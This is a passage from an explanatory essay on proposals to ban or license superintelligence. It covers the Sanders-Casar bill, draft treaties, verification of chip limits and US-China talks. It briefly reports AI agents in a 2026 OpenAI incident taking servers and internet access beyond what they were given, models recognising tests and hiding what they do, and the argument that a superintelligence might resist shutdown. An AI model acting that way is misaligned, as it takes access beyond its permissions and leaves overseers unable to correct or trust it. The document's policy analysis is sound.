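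Reason objects that the bill punishes current AI for what future systems might do. That is a fair criticism of the rule on automated research, since such research is dangerous mainly because of the systems it could produce. It applies less to the rule on weapons, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is already dangerous. The drafters could have avoided much of this problem by treating the precursors as reasons to require a licence. A model that can speed up AI research would then be inspected, and its developer would not risk prison for building it.

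In an interview transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence in a third way, as AI too powerful for humans to control or turn off. A permanent ban on such AI is easy to defend, because very few people want a machine that nobody can turn off. But the bill would also cover a superhuman system that stayed under control, so the case for the ban depends on whether such a system is possible and how anyone would know.

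### The 2025 statement and the debate over it

Supporters of a ban had agreed on a short text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, before Sanders and Casar wrote their bill. The statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

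Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No current model comes close to that on the Remote Labor Index. A bill using this definition would not restrict today's products, but a regulator that waited until a model met it might act much too late.

In November 2025, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who helped found the institute, debated the statement on the podcast *Doom Debates* with Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. Tegmark mainly argued that such a ban is how governments normally treat dangerous products. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown the regulator that the medicine is safe enough, and nobody calls this a ban on drugs. Tegmark wanted the same for AI, with the strictest standards for the most powerful systems, and thought companies would find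 ways to meet them once they had to.

Ball replied that a medicine is one product with one purpose, whereas a superintelligence would be a general technology with uses that no regulator could list in advance. Ball preferred to start with disclosure and liability and add rules as particular dangers became clear. Ball thought a system of prior approval would probably stop many useful things and might never go away. The two also disagreed about the risk of disaster, which Tegmark considers very likely if companies continue to race without regulation and Ball considers very unlikely.

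Much of the rest follows from that last disagreement. Under the inequality from the first section, a regulator should block a system when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds $B/(B+H)$. People who think disaster is either likely or practically impossible can reach a decision without a precise estimate of the benefits $B$. The details of the policy matter most to people between those two positions.

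### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a ban does not require anyone to be sure that superintelligence would be a disaster. It can be set out like this:

1. Some failures are impossible to undo, even the first time they happen.
2. Losing control of a superintelligence may be one of them.
3. Nobody can yet show that they would keep control of one.
4. Nobody should expose everyone else to a failure of that kind without first showing that they can prevent it.
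5. Therefore, governments should forbid building superintelligence until someone can show this.

Few people dispute the first premise, but technologies rarely fit it. Aviation became safe because investigators could study each crash and airlines could change the next aircraft. Most AI failures so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face, have also allowed this kind of correction. The closest thing to an exception is the release of dangerous open weights, which nobody can recall. Opponents add that laws can also be hard to undo, and Marcus objects to the bill partly for this reason. A bad ban would still be less permanent than extinction, because a later Congress could repeal it.

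The worry behind the second premise predates the current AI industry. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned early in this century that a self-improving AI could rapidly exceed human oversight. Such a system might resist correction because it could achieve almost any goal more easily if nobody switched it off, and it might outwit overseers who tried to do so.

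The objection about vague definitions matters most here. If nobody can say what superintelligence is, the premise is hard to assess and a ban based on it is hard to obey. Supporters can answer that regulators often manage without a sharp definition because they make the applicant explain what the product does. That answer works well for a licence but much less well for a criminal ban. A company unsure whether it needs a licence can ask, which takes some paperwork. But American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to tell what it forbids, and a researcher facing 20 years in prison would quickly challenge the ban on that ground.

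A critic could also accept the definition but doubt the danger, since a highly intelligent system may still have little power if it has no money, machines or permission to act. The OpenAI incident complicates this objection, because the agents got servers and internet access that nobody had given them. But they were looking for answers to a test and hurt nobody. The incident doesn't prove the premise, though it would be a worse mistake to take it as reassurance about more capable systems.

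The third premise has the best evidence. Models often recognise tests, and nobody can currently demonstrate a numerical ceiling on the risk of losing control. Ball objects that if scientists must agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it, they may have no way of finding out. Supporters can point to research on weaker models, which may show how control breaks down as ability grows. This would help, but a method that works on weaker systems could still fail on a stronger one, and at some point somebody would have to build the stronger one. The Sanders-Casar bill never permits this, while the 2025 statement would eventually permit it but does not specify who would build the system or under whose supervision.

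The obvious answer to that question is a laboratory run by one or more governments. Ball regards this as one of the worst outcomes, because only those who already control armies would then be allowed to work on the most powerful technology in history. Even without such a laboratory, enforcement would give a government a great deal of power. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, for example, the secretary could enter every AI data centre and decide which systems count as advanced. Marcus fears that authoritarians would manipulate the rules, and the secret standards of summer 2026 make this fear plausible. Tegmark's side reasonably replies that whoever controlled an unregulated superintelligence would have far more power than an inspector does. A ban could limit the danger further by letting inspectors stop a project but not continue it themselves.

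### The cost of waiting

The fourth premise is moral, and the main objection to it is that each year of delay would also lead to deaths if superintelligence could cure diseases. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, told Cappelletti that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong", and a fair comparison has to include both possibilities.

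Suppose that a ban delays superintelligence by $T$ years and that, if all went well, it would save $D$ lives a year. Let $N$ be the number of people alive, all of whom would die in the worst case, and $\Delta p$ the amount by which the delay reduces the chance of that. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it costs when

$$\Delta p \cdot N > T \cdot D, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \Delta p > \frac{TD}{N}.$$

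About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 200 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points, for example from 5% to 2%. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. Someone who doubts that the total risk is as high as 2.5%, as Ball does, would think the delay does far more harm than good if only living people count.

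The figures are invented, but the formula shows that the benefit of a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. Both sides tend to overlook this. If the chance of disaster is 50% now and would still be 50% in ten years, the delay only provides ten more years of ordinary life. That might be worth having, but it is a much weaker argument than the one supporters usually make. A ban therefore needs a plan for using the extra time, such as funding research on control.

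A permanent ban does badly by this standard because, as Marcus points out, companies would have nothing to gain from doing the research. A high bar that they could eventually clear would give them a reason to do it. Not all of the bill's supporters seem to want permanence. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks the current path will most likely end in catastrophe, told Cappelletti that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

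### Rivals abroad

A delay also does little to reduce the risk if somebody else builds the same system a few months later. Marcus says a unilateral ban would guarantee that the United States is left behind, and Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. China's best models are only months behind the American ones. A long American pause could therefore erase the lead, although Chinese developers might also slow down without new American research and models to learn from.

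How much this matters depends on whether the winner could control superintelligence. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If the first country to build it could control it, countries that had stayed out of the race would be at that country's mercy. If nobody could control it, the race has no winner, and China's government has as much reason as America's to avoid it. Tegmark makes the second argument, which follows from the third premise above. But a government might accept that nobody can yet show they could control superintelligence and still bet that its own engineers will manage it in time, or fear that its rival will make that bet.

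Sanders's answer is to negotiate, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. That example supports an agreement but offers little support for acting alone. The 1987 treaty required both countries to destroy missiles and let each inspect the other. Reagan did not permanently dismantle American missiles before asking the Soviet Union to follow. A domestic pause with an end date, or one that continued only as long as China accepted similar limits, would fit that history better than a permanent ban and would leave American negotiators with something to offer.

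Competition with China does not justify having no rules in the US. A developer in California can lose control of a system whatever China does, and rules that keep agents inside their test environment would reduce the US lead only slightly. Competition is a stronger objection to measures that stop progress for years than to those that only make it more careful.

### When a ban and a licence are the same rule

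Marcus would replace the bill's permanent ban with wording from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre would allow developers to build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy "only if and when" they can show an independent authority, with high assurance, that there is enough alignment, control and oversight. Supporters could call this a conditional ban, while Salvador could call it a training authorisation with a very demanding standard.

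They would both be right. Write $B(x)$ for "a developer may build system $x$" and $A(x)$ for "the authority has accepted that developer's evidence that $x$ will stay under control". A strict licence is the rule

$$B(x) \text{ only if } A(x),$$

and so is a ban that lasts, for each system, until its developer has met the same standard. If no evidence available today could meet the standard, both forbid every superintelligence. If a developer meets it in 2035, both allow that developer's system and no other. The name makes no difference as long as the systems covered, the standard and the authority are the same.

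The proposals differ because they fill in those terms differently.

| | What would end the prohibition | Who decides | Who could then build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill, superintelligence | A new law | Congress | Whoever the new law allows |
| 2025 statement | Scientific consensus and strong public support | Not specified | Not specified |
| Aguirre's wording | Evidence of alignment, control and oversight | An independent authority | The developer that supplied the evidence |
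| Sanders-Casar bill, advanced AI after the pause | A charter and approval of the plan | Department of Artificial Intelligence | The company with the charter |

Suppose a careful company discovers a convincing way to control a superintelligence and a careless competitor does not. Under Aguirre's wording, only the careful company would get permission. Under the 2025 statement, the prohibition would end for both companies if scientists agreed that superintelligence can be safe and the public accepted it. A ban that ends for every company at once therefore needs a licensing system to replace it.

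The statement addresses whether people want the technology at all, which licensing does not. A regulator judging safety has no reason to refuse a safe system that would put most of the population out of work. The same issue came up with human cloning, which many people would oppose even if it were medically safe. Britain used both a ban and licensing. Legislators settled the moral question of cloned babies in 2001 by banning the implantation of cloned embryos. They left technical decisions about laboratory work to an expert regulator, which in 2004 licensed a team in Newcastle to create cloned embryos for research.

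A ban is also harder to weaken quietly than a licensing standard that no one can meet. A licensing agency has applicants, deadlines and staff who may later work for the companies. If its standard is impossible to meet, companies will stand to gain billions of dollars from loosening it, and the agency can often do that without a vote. The FDA's 60-day limit in 1938 and the FAA's delegation to Boeing show how the details of an approval system can come to favour the applicant. Companies can lobby Congress too, but Congress would have to repeal a ban publicly. This is probably the best argument for calling the rule a ban and putting the condition for lifting it in the statute. It has to be weighed against the harm Congress's slowness would do if someone did solve the control problem.

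A licensing system also encourages companies to keep buying chips and training systems just below the limit if they expect permission within a few years. The country will then already be close to superintelligence if an official makes a mistake. A ban with no end date would discourage that investment and the safety research it funds. It is hard to say which effect is larger. A government could reduce the ban's main disadvantage by funding the safety research itself and charging the companies for it.

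### Resilience instead of either

Some researchers would reject both the ban and the licence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet. In their view, it may transform the economy, but people can keep control throughout, and the change will take decades because organisations need time to change how they work. They consider superintelligence an unhelpful concept because it equates intelligence with power. They focus instead on how much an AI system is allowed to do, and argue that companies have commercial reasons not to give important work to unreliable systems.

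Narayanan and Kapoor oppose rules meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands, including strict licensing, because such rules get harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper. They also object that these rules leave society dependent on a handful of companies, so that one stolen model or one bad decision could do great damage. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and recovering from harm, whatever its source. This includes finding and fixing software flaws faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents. These measures would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about AI, whereas a ban would do a lot of damage if superintelligence was never a serious danger.

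The rise in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months does not directly test this view, though it seems to count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale concerns how quickly the economy adopts AI, and they allow that abilities may improve much faster. A bigger problem for their view is that the most worrying events of 2026 happened inside AI companies, which put new models to use immediately, however slowly the rest of the economy adopts them. They also seem too confident that companies will hold back unreliable systems, given that OpenAI resumed testing without understanding what its agents had done.

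The Hugging Face break-in supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's own security alert, so an outside organisation's defences did more good than the developer's supervision. But resilience works by limiting damage and learning from it, and the argument for a ban is about a failure that would leave nobody to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that smaller failures will come first and give enough warning. This is their real disagreement with Tegmark, and it is partly about evidence. Small failures are a much less useful warning if models get better at recognising tests and hiding what they do as they become more capable.

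Resilience would be necessary even under a ban. A law passed in January 2027 would not remove the open-weight models people have already downloaded, some of which can find and exploit software flaws. Hospitals would still have to patch their computers, and DNA synthesis companies would still have to screen their orders, even if nobody ever trained a larger model.

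## Draft treaties to prevent or limit superintelligence

A national ban does not stop developers in other countries, so many of its supporters also want a treaty. No government is close to signing one, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, have written a full draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. It proposes a halt until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

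### The MIRI draft's limits on training, chips and research

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is as hard to test for as the similar definition in the Sanders-Casar bill, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then have to measure only what a developer does, not what the resulting model might be capable of.

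| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | The developer discloses its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

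The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, which is over the limit. Nobody could train another model with that much computation, although people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody can predict how much computation makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms will make models trained at the limit steadily stronger. Earlier arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

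For training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, the draft amounts to a licensing system with two rival governments as regulators, and it does not restrict their reasons for refusing approval. A Chinese inspector could hold up a harmless American model, or the reverse, and either country could veto an exemption for that model.

The chip rules would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find every such cluster and put it under monitoring, and would then update their registers every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them, but they would need permission to move a chip and supervision to destroy one. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and countries outside the agreement would normally get none.

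A limit on computation would not last long on its own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could run unmonitored, would take about 731 days to perform $10^{24}$ operations. After three years of progress at that rate, the same capability would need a 27th as much computation, and the same 16 chips could finish in

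$$\frac{731}{3^3} \approx 27 \text{ days.}$$

The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Nobody could fund, publish or teach prohibited research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These restrictions would change ordinary scientific life more than any other part of the draft, and in the United States they would raise the First Amendment problems that make research much harder to restrict than models.

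### Inspections and force

If the United States or China suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be those two countries. Each could therefore veto inspections on its own territory.

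This looks like a drafting mistake, because the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, avoids it. Under that convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. On a council of two, the same rule would let either country insist on an inspection. As written, the MIRI draft leaves each side to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. The other members would offer the whistleblowers asylum.

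If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of any country trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined. The other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still attack it if it later resumed prohibited work.

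### Two milder plans

Anthony Aguirre, who worded the conditional ban that Marcus prefers, would set much higher limits and leave more to ordinary regulation. Aguirre (2024) sets out the plan in *Close the Gates*, an essay also published as *Keep the Future Human*. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* divides the plan into four parts: companies report their computation, governments cap it, developers of the most dangerous systems face heavier liability, and a regulator issues licences.

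Aguirre's cap on training is $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's. A second cap limits a finished AI system to $10^{20}$ operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. Aguirre also counts computation more broadly than the European Commission does. If a small model learns from a larger one, the larger model's training counts too, so a developer could not stay under the cap by using a chain of models.

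The rules for a system below the caps depend on how many of three properties it has: autonomy, generality and expert-level intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has only expert-level intelligence, so its developer could train it without telling anyone. Developers would have to register a system with two of the properties before training it and get a safety case approved before releasing it. They could not start training a system with all three until a regulator had accepted their safety plan. They would also be liable for any harm that system caused, even without negligence, and their executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. These rules would give companies good reason to build tools that lack at least one of the properties, which is what Aguirre wants.

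The United States would first ask companies to pause runs above the cap, while warning other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not adopt one too. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would later check compliance. It could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if researchers found strong guarantees of safety.

Instead of banning superintelligence, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear power. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could import large numbers of the best chips only if the agency found that it met those standards. This is closer to the Chicago Convention than to a ban, because a country that stops meeting the standards loses access to something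 valuable. The restriction would be narrow, since Belfield estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are of this kind.

| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{27}$ FLOP | No fixed limit |
| General limits on AI research | Yes | No | No |
| China's role | Joint leader | Founding party | Probably outside at first |
| Main pressure on countries that refuse | Sanctions, then force | Export controls | Loss of access to chips |

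Belfield's plan would be the easiest to start, because the countries that make the best chips are American allies and could begin without China. It would also be the weakest protection against superintelligence, since Chinese developers would probably stay outside it at first. But it would let China regain access to chips by accepting safety standards, which the current export controls do not allow.

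### What inspectors can and cannot find

Big data centres are hard to hide. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, and satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat. Sales records also help, because few companies make the chips. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. Small clusters are harder to detect, since sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

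Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit and when governments could expect to have registered clusters of each size. The third column extends their figures to $10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{26}$ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
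| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

The two-year estimate for the smallest clusters is hard to reconcile with the draft's deadline of 120 days. This mismatch may not matter much, because breaking the limit is far easier than building something dangerous. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in little more than a day, but it would need another four months to match the training of a 2026 frontier model, and the low limit gives inspectors that time.

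The existing stock of chips is a bigger worry. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. These chips are presumably scattered among many buyers, and gathering them in one place would make them easier to spot. But even the low estimate is 20 times the number in the largest smuggling case described earlier.

Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, which are good enough for answering users but not for conventional training. Belfield describes another, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run. Training by trial and error makes both methods less reliable, because much of that training consists of producing answers, as in ordinary use.

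Aguirre disagrees with Scher and colleagues at MIRI about how much enforcement could be built into the chips themselves. Aguirre believes that today's chips already have the security features needed for a first version, in which a chip stops working unless an authority keeps renewing its permission. Scher and colleagues think a government could defeat the protections in current chips, and that better ones are two to five years away. They would keep inspectors on site until then. Their caution seems justified, given how much effort a government would put into breaking the protections.

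Military and intelligence data centres will be even harder to inspect. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive checks there, which is probably the only way to get militaries to accept it, but anyone trying to cheat would choose those sites.

Algorithms leave almost no physical trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so a government could keep track of most of them. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and one good idea can match years of ordinary progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

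Existing models may also do the research themselves. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that running these models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption looks weaker now that METR estimates AI's help with research has sped up progress at Anthropic. If a monitored data centre can legally run thousands of models that do research, inspectors would have to know what those models are working on, which is far more intrusive than counting computing operations.

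### When cheating pays

Detection does not have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose that a government would gain $G$ from a secret project that nobody discovers and would lose $L$ if others caught it, and that the probability of detection is $d$. Compliance pays when

$$dL > (1-d)G, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad d > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

A 20% chance of detection is enough to deter a violation if the penalty is four times the gain from succeeding, but the chance has to be above 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty.

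Several weak methods can add up to a strong one. Five independent methods that each have a 30% chance of exposing a project would together catch it with probability

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

Real detection methods are less independent than that, because a state that can hide a building from satellites can probably also falsify its sales records and frighten its technicians into silence.

Inspectors have to find a secret project before it succeeds, so the project's length matters as well. If they have a 5% chance of finding it each month, they will catch 46% of projects that last a year but only 19% of those that last four months. To deter a four-month project, the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain. Better algorithms shorten projects, so they weaken deterrence even if inspections don't get worse.

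$G$ is zero for a leader who believes that nobody can control a superintelligence. Good evidence on whether control is possible could therefore help a treaty as much as a large inspection force, if leaders believed it.

The penalty $L$ is least credible against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The council works by consensus, so it could not punish either country without that country's vote, and the other would have to act alone. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for force in the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could start a nuclear war, and each side knows that the other would hesitate to do it.

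### Nuclear inspection and the Biological Weapons Convention

Nuclear inspection is the most encouraging precedent, though it took a long time to develop. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and Belfield notes that it did not have a model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. It now monitors more than 700 sites, with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals on equipment and material. Intelligence from member states helped it uncover secret nuclear work in Iran and North Korea.

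Uncovering a nuclear weapons program did not always stop it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it disarm. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and also built weapons. Most people would still call the treaty a success, because many more countries could have built bombs and did not. Supporters of the MIRI draft cannot accept a similar record, because they think a single superintelligence could be fatal. AI models would also be harder to inspect than uranium. IAEA inspectors can return to a uranium stockpile and weigh it, but a finished model fits on a few hard drives, and a government can copy it before inspectors arrive.

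The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a country can secretly break a ban when there are no inspectors. The treaty came into force in 1975 and bans the whole class of weapons, but it has no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and went on to expand a huge secret programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme only in 1992.

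In the inequality, $d$ was close to zero, so the convention restrained only countries that saw little to gain from the weapons. It still did some good because there were many such countries, but superintelligence would be much more tempting than those weapons were.

In the 1990s, governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against them because it feared for its trade secrets, and the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. AI companies would have a stronger case for the same objection, since the MIRI draft would let coalition officials see their training code and data. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles suggests a possible compromise. Inspectors could weigh the trucks leaving a factory and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. Power meters and network monitors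 could serve a similar purpose at a data centre, though Scher and colleagues doubt that they would be enough on their own.

### The objection that rivals would never agree

The most common objection to these plans is that the United States and China would never accept them. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to do so. Little has changed since. President Trump still speaks of superintelligence as a race to win, and Beijing objects to the chip controls that Congress is about to tighten. The United States would also give up more than China under the draft. Each country would keep its existing models, so the United States would keep its lead of some months but lose the chance to widen it.

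However, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, even though they distrusted each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now. The Soviets refused inspections on their territory, so each side checked compliance by satellite. By 1991 the two countries had agreed to hundreds of on-site inspections and to retire thousands of warheads each. China and the United States have also reached one small agreement on AI, in 2024, to keep it from controlling nuclear weapons.

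These examples show that enemies can reach a deal when both see the danger, but only slowly. The Cold War powers took decades to move from satellite monitoring to on-site inspections. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of almost 60,000 in a decade, and the chip register would be useless long before then. The objection that rivals can never agree is therefore weak, and a much stronger objection is that they cannot agree in time.

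Scher and colleagues try to shorten the process by starting with small steps. The first steps would be a joint declaration by the two leaders, a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and early research on verification. Secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs would follow, and binding limits would come only after that. A serious accident could speed up the process, as the Cuban missile crisis sped up the creation of the first nuclear hotline, but nobody can count on an accident being frightening enough to prompt action and small enough to survive.

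### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to take small steps. In the week before President Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, their negotiators discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). American officials also announced plans for a hotline on which each side could warn the other of AI incidents. The summit ended on September 25 without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

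Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither statement mentions limits on training, chips or research. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave American regulation "exactly where it is".

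Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early November that the US-China AI dialogue had started, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The next round of talks had not yet taken place by November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent wanted each country to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents with its models. Neither government had publicly explained who would staff the warning channel, what counted as serious or how the other side should respond to a warning.

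The channel will also depend on what companies tell their governments. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI's own alert. So if the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, the Chinese government might well have known before the US government did.
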